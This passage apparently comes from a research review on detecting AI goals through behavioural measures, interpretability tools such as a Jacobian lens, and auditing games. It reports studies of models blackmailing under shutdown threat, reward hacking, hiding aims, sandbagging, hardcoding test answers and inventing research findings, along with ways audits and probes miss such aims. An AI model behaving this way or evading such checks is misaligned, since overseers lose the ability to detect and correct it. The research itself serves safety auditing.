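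Most people would rightly dismiss the second account of the chess program as absurd, but they would be relying on what they know about chess programs, not on the moves. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that a preference for simple explanations can't replace that kind of knowledge. The same ambiguity arises in more plausible cases. When a model leaves a known obstacle out of its report, it may want to avoid interruption, or it may want to report everything but be bad at judging what a reader needs.

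Inverse reinforcement learning still has uses with language models. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) recommends it for studying the opaque reward functions that developers derive from human feedback. But an analyst who uses it needs an assumption about the system's rationality, which has to come from another source.

### Experiments that can identify a goal

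Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter with enough power over the environment can recover an optimal agent's reward function to any desired precision, apart from the choice of units. The experimenter first builds environments in which the agent's choice to stay in one state or move to another shows which of the two it prefers. The experimenter can put many such pairs in one environment, so each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. The same procedure finds the worst state.

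The experimenter then offers the agent a choice between staying in some state for certain and taking a gamble, with probability $\alpha$ of landing in the worst state and $1-\alpha$ in the best. If the agent is indifferent at $\alpha=0.3$, the state is worth 0.7 on a scale from worst (0) to best (1). The experimenter finds the point of indifference for all the states at once by repeatedly halving the range of possible $\alpha$ for each. With 1,000 states, the experimenter needs about 10 environments to find the best state, 10 to find the worst, and 7 to place the rest to within 0.01.

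That is very few experiments for a problem that people had considered ill-posed, but the conditions are demanding. The agent must always act optimally and have the same non-constant reward function in every environment. The experimenter must know the full list of states, observe what the agent would do in each, and be able to make any action lead to any state. Arghal and colleagues think such assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models, so their grid-world study adds internal evidence. The experiment is hard even to picture, because a company would have to offer its model a gamble between the best and worst states of the world, and the model would have to believe the offer.

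Amin and Singh also tested a setting closer to a real laboratory, where the experimenter could only move the walls of a 10-by-10 maze. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, all of the many combinations of maze and method they tried misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5. They then chose each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, and proved that this simple rule needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible strategy. A tester with a limited budget can use this rule without relying on the theorem, by running the next trial where the remaining reward functions disagree most.

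### Telling unwillingness from inability

A system that fails to reach a goal may not be able to reach it, or may not be trying very hard. The difference matters for control, because a more capable successor would fix the inability, while a lack of effort may mean that the system is serving some other goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by measuring a model's abilities on small tasks and checking whether it uses them on a larger one. They define goal-directedness as

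$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{S_{\text{actual}}-S_{\text{random}}}{S_{\text{able}}-S_{\text{random}}}.$$

Each $S$ is an average score. $S_{\text{actual}}$ is what the model achieves, $S_{\text{random}}$ is what acting at random would achieve, and $S_{\text{able}}$ is the best that any policy with the model's measured abilities could achieve. A model that does as well as its abilities allow gets 1, even if it does the task badly.

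The tasks involve stacking simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one, the model has to build the tallest two-block tower it can. It doesn't know the heights, but it can measure a block as often as it likes, with a typical error of 10% each time. The researchers test the model's measuring ability separately by asking it for the height of a single block and recording its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of that size and always picks the two blocks with the highest estimated heights. Suppose random pairs average 15 cm, the simulated builder averages 17 cm, and the model averages 16.2 cm. The model beats random pairs by 1.2 cm and the simulated builder beats them by 2 cm, so the model's goal-directedness is 1.2/2, or 0.6.

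In another task, the model must plan two towers as close in height as possible, which requires thinking through different arrangements. In a third, it must also build the towers, while the environment replaces 20% of its actions with random ones and interrupts it 20% of the time with passages from Wikipedia. The last task combines the earlier tasks.

Everitt and colleagues ran these tests on eight models in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, although no task involved more than five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The most common failing was measuring too little. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each only once. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built a given arrangement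 almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than the other models when they had to choose the arrangement first. The longer text of the larger tasks didn't explain the drop in performance.

The score seems to reflect more than quirks of block-stacking. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and a different test, which counted how persistently a model rebuilt a tower that kept falling, gave mostly similar results. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement the model stayed well below what its abilities allowed.

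The models tested are now old, and the researchers had to leave out the reasoning models of the time because they kept inventing the environment's replies. A more lasting limitation is that the method measures only effort towards the goal in the prompt, so a low score doesn't show whether something is competing with that goal or the model is lax. Everitt and colleagues suggest that training to keep answers short and finish on time may compete with it. The method also assumes that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones. If a model deliberately held back on the small tasks too, its measured ability would fall along with its performance, and it could score close to 1.

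A high score can also be a cause for concern. Everitt and colleagues point out that only a very goal-directed system will use unethical means to a distant end, and that much of ethics is about pursuing goals only partially, such as making money but not by fraud. A company might therefore want a model that scores high on the towers but still stops at a locked door.

### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

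Everitt's team takes the goal as given. A tester who doubts that the system has that goal at all needs a measure of how well the goal accounts for what it does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, build one from Dennett's idea that a goal is worth attributing if it helps to predict. They take a candidate utility function $U$, which assigns a value to each outcome, and use it to predict the system's choices by the formula for an imperfect agent given earlier. They then compare the predictions with blind guessing. For a single choice among $n$ actions, the score is

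$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log\pi_\beta(a\mid s)-\log\tfrac{1}{n}\right].$$

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. It is called "maximum entropy" because the predictions assume as little as possible beyond how well the system performs on $U$. Because MEG uses the $\beta$ that predicts best, a system that pursues $U$ imperfectly can still score above zero.

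In MacDermott and colleagues' running example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which holds cheese, and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. If cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1, the best choice of $\beta$ is $\log 2$, which predicts exactly that rate. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is then −0.50, against −0.69 for random guessing, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum, and so does a mouse that always runs away from it. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and note that one could make the score negative for a system that does worse than chance.

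When nobody knows the system's utility function, the tester can search a class of functions for the one with the highest score, but that function may not be the one the system is optimising. In one experiment, an agent in a small grid world had to avoid a cliff and reach a goal region, which the researchers enlarged from one square to a strip of squares. As the region grew, the score for the true reward fell, because more policies would have reached the region by luck. The score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, and its behaviour fitted a preference for those particular squares better than the reward it was optimising.

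This measure also can't always distinguish final goals from instrumental ones. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, it must score at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later. An agent that cares about next week will therefore look as though it cares about tomorrow. A tester who can't wait a week will still find evidence of goal-directedness in the meantime, but that evidence doesn't show how far ahead the goal reaches, which a company needs to know before it allows long unsupervised runs.

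The measure also depends on which outcomes the tester thinks to include. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets a perfect score for the goal of taking exactly those actions, so MacDermott and colleagues see little point in scoring a language model on the text it outputs. A system might also get a low score despite being strongly directed towards an outcome the tester left out, so they treat a low score as a lack of evidence for goal-directedness, not as evidence of its absence.

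### Predicting an agent in a new environment

A tester who knows a system's goal exactly may still be unable to predict what it will do in a new setting, because its actions also depend on its beliefs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much a tester can infer from past behaviour in that case.

They assume that the AI acts as if it had an internal model of cause and effect, and that it chooses whatever this model predicts will give the highest utility. They also assume that the observer's data include the AI's decisions, what follows from them, and that utility. Finally, they assume that the AI is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where the observer watched it. These assumptions are generous because they describe a competent, rational system whose goal is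 known.

The main example is an AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, so that as many patients as possible recover. Recovery depends partly on blood pressure, which is at one of two levels. In the population the AI learned from, 40% of patients have blood pressure at level 1. Treatment B works for all of these patients and treatment A for half of them. A company now wants to use the AI for people who take a second drug that holds everyone's blood pressure at level 1. Which treatment will the AI prefer?

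The second drug changes nothing for the original 40%, so B still cures all of them (40% of the population) and A cures half (20%). The other 60% have never had this blood pressure, and the data don't show how they'd respond. If the AI believes that B would cure all of them and A none, it expects B to cure 100% of the population and A 20%, a lead of 80 percentage points for B. If it believes that A would cure all of them and B none, it expects B to cure 40% and A 80%, a lead of 40 points for A. Both sets of beliefs are consistent with everything the AI has seen and done, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

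Bellot and colleagues' first theorem gives the exact condition for ruling one out. In this simple case, where patients either recover or don't and the AI knows nothing else about them, the observer can be sure that the AI will avoid A if and only if

$$P_B(\text{level 1, recovery})+P_A(\text{level 1, no recovery})>1.$$

Here the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. With the same success rates, the sum would exceed 1 if more than two thirds of the original patients had been at level 1. Behaviour is therefore a better guide to a new environment when the new conditions were already common in the old one. Watching the AI in several environments can narrow the range. A further theorem shows that if the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will change, and not how, no past behaviour rules out any decision.

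The guarantee weakens when the goal is also uncertain. If the AI is maximising its own notion of health, which agrees with the measured recoveries at least 90% of the time, the guaranteed minimum for B's lead over A drops from −0.4 to −0.64. If the observer can assume nothing about how the AI's real utility relates to the measured one, the minimum is −1, the lowest possible value, and the data are no help. Anyone observing a model with a hidden aim is in this position until somebody finds evidence that links the aim to the model's observed behaviour.

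Behaviour can still help predict what AI systems will do. Under the theorems' assumptions, an observer can sometimes prove a good deal from behaviour in the original environments. The theorems give the range of possible beliefs without assigning probabilities within it, so a preference for A might be possible but very unlikely. A company that needs to know whether a risk is above or below 6.7% can't tell from a bound. The theorems also don't establish that language models have internal models of the required kind, or how wide the range would be for any existing product. The company could test the AI on a few patients who take the second drug, or learn more about the causes involved, and Bellot and colleagues show that some causal knowledge of this sort tightens the bounds. But the theorems do rule out a guarantee for new conditions based only on a long record of good behaviour.

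### Whether there is a goal to measure

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that none of these measures can be objective. If there is no cheese, they point out, MacDermott's mouse will wander about in the same way whether or not it wants cheese. If a black hole replaces the cheese, the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, and whether it counts as pursuing the black hole depends on how the analyst sets up the model. MacDermott and colleagues had already addressed part of this objection by proving that a system scores zero for any outcome it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score available in that case, so it hardly shows that the mouse has no interest in cheese. MacDermott and colleagues don't read a low score that way either. Rajcic and Søgaard grant that Everitt's method could in theory deal with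 such cases because it allows for ability.

Their deeper objection is that any description of a goal can be refined indefinitely. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any cheese, now or later, or just an end to its hunger. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows how well a modelling framework fits a system, not a property of the system itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) answers this kind of worry by arguing that a formal measure makes the interpretation explicit, because using one always requires specifying which candidate goal is being scored. The paper accepts that a high score shows only that behaviour looks like the pursuit of some goal, not that the goal is the agent's own.

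That reply is enough for most control decisions. A company only has to separate the descriptions of its coding model's goal that predict different behaviour on its servers, not find the one true description. It can ignore the difference between aiming to pass the tests and aiming to pass them neatly, unless the model would do something worse for the sake of neatness. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves are willing to accept the measures as practical tools if people state the assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings.

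The objection about groups is harder to answer. If two mice in the grid are competing for the same cheese and one walks away, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. An observer who wants to infer both mice's goals has to solve this problem for each of them. The standard measures assume a single agent whose surroundings don't react to it strategically, and the methods that drop this assumption need computation that grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A company that runs many agents together can't rely on scoring each one alone and adding up the results.

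Rajcic and Søgaard prefer to put groups of agents into realistic simulations and observe their behaviour without attributing goals to them. This would catch some dangers that tests of a single agent miss. But they concede that the way people use these agents keeps changing, so a simulation of today's uses may not resemble next year's. A tester still needs some guess about the agents' goals to decide which unfamiliar situations to simulate.

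## Looking inside the system for goals and plans

Two goals that have led to the same behaviour so far may still differ inside the system. Researchers can examine the inside of a language model far more thoroughly than a human brain. They can record every number the model computes, change any of them, and run the model again on the same text, but working out what the numbers mean is harder.

A language model splits text into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has a list of numbers for each token, called an activation, which the next layer modifies. In GPT-OSS-20B, the model that navigated the grid worlds, each activation has 2,880 numbers. The activations after the last layer determine what the model writes next. If the model has formed a plan before writing any of it, the plan must be somewhere in these activations.

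Evidence for such a plan is weak if researchers can only read the plan from an activation, and stronger if they can trace how the model computes with it. The strongest evidence comes from interventions, in which researchers change the supposed plan and the model's actions change to match.

### Why readable information may go unused

A probe can read information from an activation even if that information has no effect on what the model does. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, $h_1$ for the direction of the goal and $h_2$ for the number of walls, and the next layer computes $3h_1+0h_2$. A probe can recover the number of walls perfectly from $h_2$, but changing $h_2$ from 10 to 50 doesn't change the layer's output.

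If the activation contains a good copy of the map, a powerful probe could also learn to solve the maze itself and produce a route that the model never worked out. So a researcher who finds a plan with a probe still has to check that the model made the plan and uses it.

### A map and a plan in the grid world

Arghal and colleagues measured GPT-OSS-20B's behaviour, then looked inside the model for a map and a plan. They made 300grids, from 7 to 15 squares a side and from fully open to maze-like, and ran the model ten times on each. The share of optimal moves fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest, and from 100% on open grids to 67% on the most maze-like.

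They then checked whether the model was relying on a habit such as "go right", which had misled the CoinRun agent. They mirrored each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, flipped it along its diagonal, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes makes a grid harder, and none significantly changed the model's performance.

The runs without a door had already shown that the useless key made a difference. In a further test, the grid had two equally short routes to the goal, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grids without a key (71% against 76%). Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys help players progress in games, and that the instruction to reach the goal square didn't always override this.

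To look for an internal map, they recorded activations just before the model began to reason and trained a probe to label each square as the model's own position, the goal, a wall or open space. The probe labelled about 70% of squares correctly, and 75.7% on 11 by 11 grids. A simpler probe, limited to weighted sums of the activations, labelled 39.1% correctly on the same grids, so the model doesn't seem to store the map in a form that is simple to read. The first probe almost always marked the goal's true square as the goal, but it also marked neighbouring squares. Its best guess was, on average, less than two steps from the true square, even on the largest grids. It was less accurate for walls.

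The decoded map helps distinguish inability from a lack of effort, which is difficult from behaviour alone. If a move is wrong on the real grid but right on the model's own map, the error lies in the map, and the model may still be trying to reach the goal. On average, 57.9% of the model's non-optimal moves were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of its failures came from an inaccurate map of the grid rather than weak goal-directedness.

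The conclusion is plausible, but the figure is hard to judge without a baseline. The model has only four possible moves, and on an open grid two of them are often optimal, so even a wrong map would match many mistakes by chance. The reverse comparison also favours the real grid, since 61% to 87% of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, depending on grid size, were right on the real one. Arghal and colleagues think this is because they had reduced each imprecise decoded position to a single square. When they allowed several candidate positions for the model and the goal, the decoded maps accounted for more of its moves than the real grid did, but allowing more candidates also makes a move more likely to count as correct.

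They trained another probe to predict the model's next ten moves all at once, so that it couldn't use each move to guess the next, for instance by continuing in a straight line. The probe got the next move right 41.5% of the time using activations from before the model reasoned and 66.5% using those from afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. The earlier activations were better for predicting the first five moves together. With them, the probe got all five right 7.3% of the time, against about 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a low standard, since real routes often run straight. But a larger probe did no better overall, which suggests that the probe wasn't solving the maze itself.

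Reasoning also made the map harder to read, lowering the probe's accuracy from 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that as the model reasons, its activations hold less information about the layout and the longer route and more about the next move. Anyone who monitored only the activations just before each action could therefore miss the longer plan.

So far, Arghal and colleagues had shown only that this information could be read from the model. To test whether the model used it, they took pairs of grids in which the position of the model or the goal differed, so that different moves were correct, and copied activations from one grid's run into the other's. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying every layer at once did change it, provided they copied the activations at the tokens describing the grid or just before the answer. But replacing everything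 the model has computed about a grid is close to giving it a different grid, so this doesn't show where the plan is. They think the information is distributed across layers, and they describe establishing a causal link between the map and the model's behaviour as an open challenge.

The study also can't show whether the model represented the key as something to obtain or was drawn towards it without doing so, because its probes had no label for the key. Knowing which would have been more useful to someone worried that a model has the wrong goal.

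### Features and circuits

A probe can find only what a researcher has decided to look for. Other methods search the activations for the concepts the model itself uses. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei describes how this work developed at Anthropic, the company he runs, which makes the Claude models. Researchers first hoped that each neuron, or single computing unit, would represent one concept. A few did, but most responded to many unrelated words and ideas, because a model can represent more concepts than it has neurons by using combinations of neurons.

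A sparse autoencoder can separate many of these combinations. It learns a large dictionary of patterns, called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for hedging or hesitating. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million would be at most 3% of them.

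Researchers can also strengthen a feature and observe how the model's output changes. When Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. The feature clearly affected what the model wrote, but this doesn't show what the feature normally contributes to an answer.

Researchers trace circuits, which are groups of features that activate one another in sequence. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which together with one for "capital" activates one for Austin. Knowing this circuit helps researchers predict what the model would answer if another feature replaced the one for Texas. Amodei writes that researchers had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and he expects a model to contain millions.

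### Changing a plan and watching the action change

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports the most extensive interventions on plans so far. The work was done mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds the pattern of activation that makes the model more likely to write that word, immediately or later.

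To build the lens, they calculate how a tiny change to the activation $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ would change the final layer's activations, for the same token and for all later ones. They average the result over 1,000 pieces of text to get a table $J_\ell$, and then compute

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

$W_U$ is the model's table for turning a final activation into word scores, "norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words. Because of the averaging, the list contains words that the activation tends to make the model write across many contexts, including some it won't write in this context.

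Researchers can use the same patterns to swap one concept for another. If an activation contains 5 units of the "spider" pattern and 1 unit of the "ant" pattern, the swap leaves 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant" and changes nothing else. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the lens although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When they swapped "spider" for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8.

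They also changed one of the model's plans. They gave the model the first line of a couplet, ending in "night". Before it had written any of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the model went on to end the line with "the coming fight". When they swapped "fight" for "light", it wrote "morning light" instead. The word before the rhyme changed too, so the model had chosen the ending early and was writing towards it. Anthropic's researchers had already traced this kind of planning through circuits, as Amodei mentions.

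In a third experiment, the model had to choose between A and B. It had chosen A last time, and the prompt described the result as making it either happy or sad. At the end of the prompt, the lens showed words like "repeat" in the happy case and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping these patterns between the two cases reversed the model's choice in both. This is closer to a goal than a rhyme is, because the model turned a description of success or failure into a strategy and then acted on it.

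Across 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, swapping the model's internal pattern for that step produced the answer that matched the new step in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. These swaps took effect at earlier layers than swaps of the answer itself, as one would expect if the model first works out the animal ("spider") and then its number of legs ("8"). This ordering is evidence against the alternative explanation that the pattern for "spider" simply contains some of the pattern for "8".

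Arghal and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Bush and colleagues and by Taufeeque and colleagues, as finding something similar to language models' forward planning in other architectures. Taufeeque's team studied a recurrent network that plays Sokoban. A recurrent network feeds its earlier state back into its computation. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back, so a careless push may make the puzzle impossible to finish.

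Anthropic invited outside reviews of the lens, and Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) includes an attempt to replicate the results. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, and two junior researchers built a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with published weights. They reproduced several findings, often in a weaker form, but could not reproduce the poetry and arithmetic results. On the questions with an intermediate step, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the step, so these tests don't show that Qwen reasoned in two stages. Nanda thinks the questions may have been too easy, and that experimental error or a weaker model could explain the other failures. For now, the rhyme experiment is good evidence about one of Anthropic's models but much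 weaker evidence about language models in general.

### Information the model has but doesn't use

Gurnee and colleagues also found a clear case in which a model used readable information for some tasks but not others. They showed it passages in Spanish and swapped its internal "Spanish" pattern for "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was about as readable in the lens during this task as during the others, so someone relying on the reading alone could not have known that the model wasn't using it to continue the passage.

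The lens can also miss information that the model is using, if that information is in a form the lens can't detect. When the model continues a passage whose lines are all about the same length, it has to track how many characters it has written in order to break each line in the right place. It broke the lines well, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same swap had no effect on where the model broke its lines.

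Another experiment shows that a signal's size can be a poor guide to its effect. For 90 questions with an unstated intermediate step, Gurnee and colleagues built a probe for that step without using the lens and split what it detected into two parts. The part made up of lens patterns accounted for only 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the other part changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when they held the lens patterns fixed. Most of what the probe detected therefore had little direct effect on the answer.

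Gurnee and colleagues interpret these patterns as a small shared workspace where the model holds a few things that many of its other processes can use, while practised skills run without it. When they removed the ten strongest patterns at each token, across a wide band of layers, the model could still classify sentiment and extract facts from a passage, but its accuracy on questions with an intermediate step fell to near zero. Its performance on maths problems fell much less when it could write out its working, presumably because it could then keep intermediate results in the text.

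### From words to goals

A rhyme or an intermediate fact lasts for one answer, but a company wants to know about aims that persist across tasks. The lens gives some evidence about these aims, but that evidence is harder to interpret.

Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a test in which it works as an e-mail assistant and learns that an executive is having an affair, then that the same executive plans to shut it down. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes this as an attempt to bait the model into blackmail. "Leverage" and "blackmail" appeared in the lens as the model read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" appeared as it read about the shutdown. The model did not attempt blackmail in any of the 180 runs. The words show that it had recognised the opportunity, but they can't by themselves show that it intended to take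 it.

The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional", a sign of evaluation awareness. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the patterns for such words, the model wrote that it was being tested in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs. They conclude that recognising the test had helped keep the model well behaved. It still refused in most runs, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

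Nanda expects some real effect but considers the experiment confounded. Removing the patterns also makes the model less likely to write words such as "test", and writing them can affect what it does next. In the original runs, however, the model never attempted blackmail even when it didn't mention a test, so the change in what it wrote may not fully explain the result.

Two other experiments used models that researchers had deliberately trained to behave badly. One model had learned to cater to the biases of the system that scored its answers and to hide this from users. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens even on unrelated prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?", but never in a comparison model without the hidden aim. The other model had learned to cheat on coding tasks. The lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" as the model began answering ordinary coding requests.

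The second result is less clear than it looks, because the deceptive words were already common in the lens after the first stage of training, in which the cheating model was trained only on documents describing ways of cheating. It learned to cheat later, through reinforcement learning. The words may therefore partly reflect the content of those documents, and may not distinguish a model that has learned about cheating from one that will cheat. Nanda isn't particularly impressed by this result either, because he suspects that this kind of misalignment is easy to detect. He is much more impressed by the result for the model that pleased its scoring system, but he isn't sure how well it would apply to real models, since deliberately training an aim into a model can make it represent the narrow subject of that training all the time. An aim that arose during ordinary training might leave a much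 fainter trace.

An experiment with Haiku 4.5 gives better evidence that these patterns can influence conduct. Gurnee and colleagues trained the model to write an ethical reflection whenever someone interrupted its work and asked for one. They then tested it without interruptions, in cases where an agent had fabricated a software bug and the model had to report on progress. Training lowered its dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, where 0 means openly admitting the fabrication and 1 means presenting the bug as real. Words such as "honestly" and "truth" also became more prominent in the lens. Removing 176 of these patterns raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at 0.25, so most of the improvement depended on them.

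These methods do not show a goal directly. The lens covers only concepts that have a single token, and it lists words without showing how they relate. A list containing "user", "stop" and "avoid" might come from a model that intends to avoid being stopped by the user, or from one that intends to stop because the user wants to avoid something. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a harmful behaviour could become so well practised that it bypasses the workspace, as line-breaking does. A reading that shows nothing alarming is therefore weaker evidence than an alarming one that an intervention has confirmed.

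### How much understanding is needed

Some researchers want interpretability to reveal everything important inside a model, while others want it to answer particular questions well enough to act on. Amodei argues for the more ambitious aim. He wants something like a very accurate MRI scanner for AI, with a high probability of detecting a wide range of problems, such as deception, power-seeking and weaknesses that let users bypass a model's restrictions. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix the problems they found, and scan it again.

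His main argument is that some problems can't be found reliably from outside. Looking for deception by talking to a model, he writes, is a bit like asking someone whether they are a terrorist. From outside, researchers can find a trick that defeats a model's restrictions only by trying it, and there are too many possible tricks to try them all. If they could see inside, they might be able to block all of them systematically and know what dangerous information the model had, which they couldn't claim to do by looking only for particular dangers.

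Amodei argues that the aim is realistic because the field moved quickly from a few neurons to millions of features and the first circuits. He also cites an exercise in which several teams, some using interpretability tools, found a flaw that others had planted in a model. He bets strongly that the full scan will exist within 5 to 10 years, but worries that powerful AI may come first. He thinks partial progress would still help, because each advance makes problems easier to diagnose.

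Nanda thinks the lens is worth rebuilding for Google's Gemini models, even though he expects it to miss important things, raise many false alarms and be no help at all in some investigations. He says that basically no existing interpretability technique could reliably flag everything important. When a model has done something strange, investigators first need possible explanations and then ways to test them. He thinks the lens is clearly useful for finding explanations and less so for testing them.

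One test of Claude Opus 4.5 greatly impressed Nanda. The model searched for recent research, received fabricated results, ignored them and reported findings it had invented instead. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggested that the model had taken the results for a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate it through text it reads. Nanda says he wouldn't have thought of this explanation. The lens also requires little data or computing time. His team used 25 short pieces of text for its main version, and a rough lens for a model with 397 billion weights took about an hour on eight chips. Investigators can therefore use it alongside other methods and compare the results.

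This partly answers the objection that targeted checks find only what someone thought to look for. A tester who infers goals from behaviour has to list the candidate goals, and a probe needs a label for each thing it reads. The lens can suggest candidates that nobody had listed, which investigators can then test with interventions or new trials, without understanding the rest of the model. But they will still miss any candidate that nobody listed and that never appears in the lens, and Nanda doesn't claim otherwise.

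How complete the understanding must be depends on the control decision. Suppose a company puts the chance of a dangerous hidden aim at 15%, and its threshold for release is the 6.7% worked out earlier. If a set of checks would find such an aim 60% of the time and never raised a false alarm, a clean result would lower the probability to

$$\frac{0.15\times0.4}{0.15\times0.4+0.85}=6.6\%,$$

which is just low enough. If the checks found only half of such aims, it would be 8.1%, and the company should hold the model back. To publish the weights, where the threshold was 0.1%, it would need checks that find about 99.4% of them. Targeted checks might support the ordinary release, but only something close to Amodei's scan could support publication. In either case the company has to know the detection rate, and it can't measure that rate on a model whose aims nobody knows.

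## Testing whether an audit would find a hidden aim

Researchers measure how often an audit succeeds by planting a hidden aim themselves, in an exercise called an auditing game. One group trains a model to have a particular aim and conceal it, and a second group, who don't know the aim, searches for it. The share of searches that succeed is the audit's detection rate.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether human auditors could find a language model's hidden aim. They gave the model the aim of reward hacking, a form of specification gaming, and trained it not to admit this. Three of the four auditing teams found the aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

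Three of the four teams found the hidden aim, which suggests a detection rate of 75%, but with so few teams the 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 99%. All four teams also searched the same model, so adding more teams would have shown only how easy that one aim was to find. Auditors also can't repeat the search once they know the answer. In July 2025, Bricken and colleagues made the audit repeatable by replacing the teams with AI agents, though they still used Marks's model.

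A detection rate also means little without a false-alarm rate, which researchers can measure only if some of the models they test don't have the problem. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included such models. One team prepared some models that under certain conditions would sandbag, or deliberately do worse on a test than they could, and others that wouldn't. A second team had to tell them apart. In a trial with two sandbaggers and three normal models, the second team mostly succeeded by talking to the models and reading transcripts, but missed one sandbagger. In the main game, methods that used only the models' inputs and outputs missed sandbagging and flagged many normal models as sandbaggers. Methods that examined the models' internals did better but could also fail.

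### How AuditBench works

Sheshadri and colleagues wanted to measure how often an audit detects a hidden aim, using many different aims. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a model with published weights, to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours are mild, such as flattering every user or getting peppier as a conversation goes on. Others are more serious. One version quietly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another, when given a programming problem it can't solve, writes in the answers the tests expect and presents the result as a complete solution.

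Sheshadri and colleagues trained four models for each behaviour, combining two ways of implanting it with two ways of teaching the model to keep quiet about it. Half of the models learned the behaviour from 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which PRISM-4 had behaved this way.

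After this training, the models often confessed when asked. To reduce this, the researchers had an automated questioner extract confessions and another model rewrite the answers without the admissions. They trained half of the models to imitate the rewritten answers. They trained the rest to also avoid the original confessions, which made those models confess even less. All 56 still showed their behaviour more strongly than the untrained Llama did.

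The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could give the model being audited instructions, ask it questions and hold long conversations with it. After writing 25,000 tokens, the auditor had to submit ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model judged whether any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the auditor 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

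### Which tools helped

Using only ordinary conversation, the investigator found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs. It did best on behaviours that show up in everyday answers, such as flattery and self-promotion.

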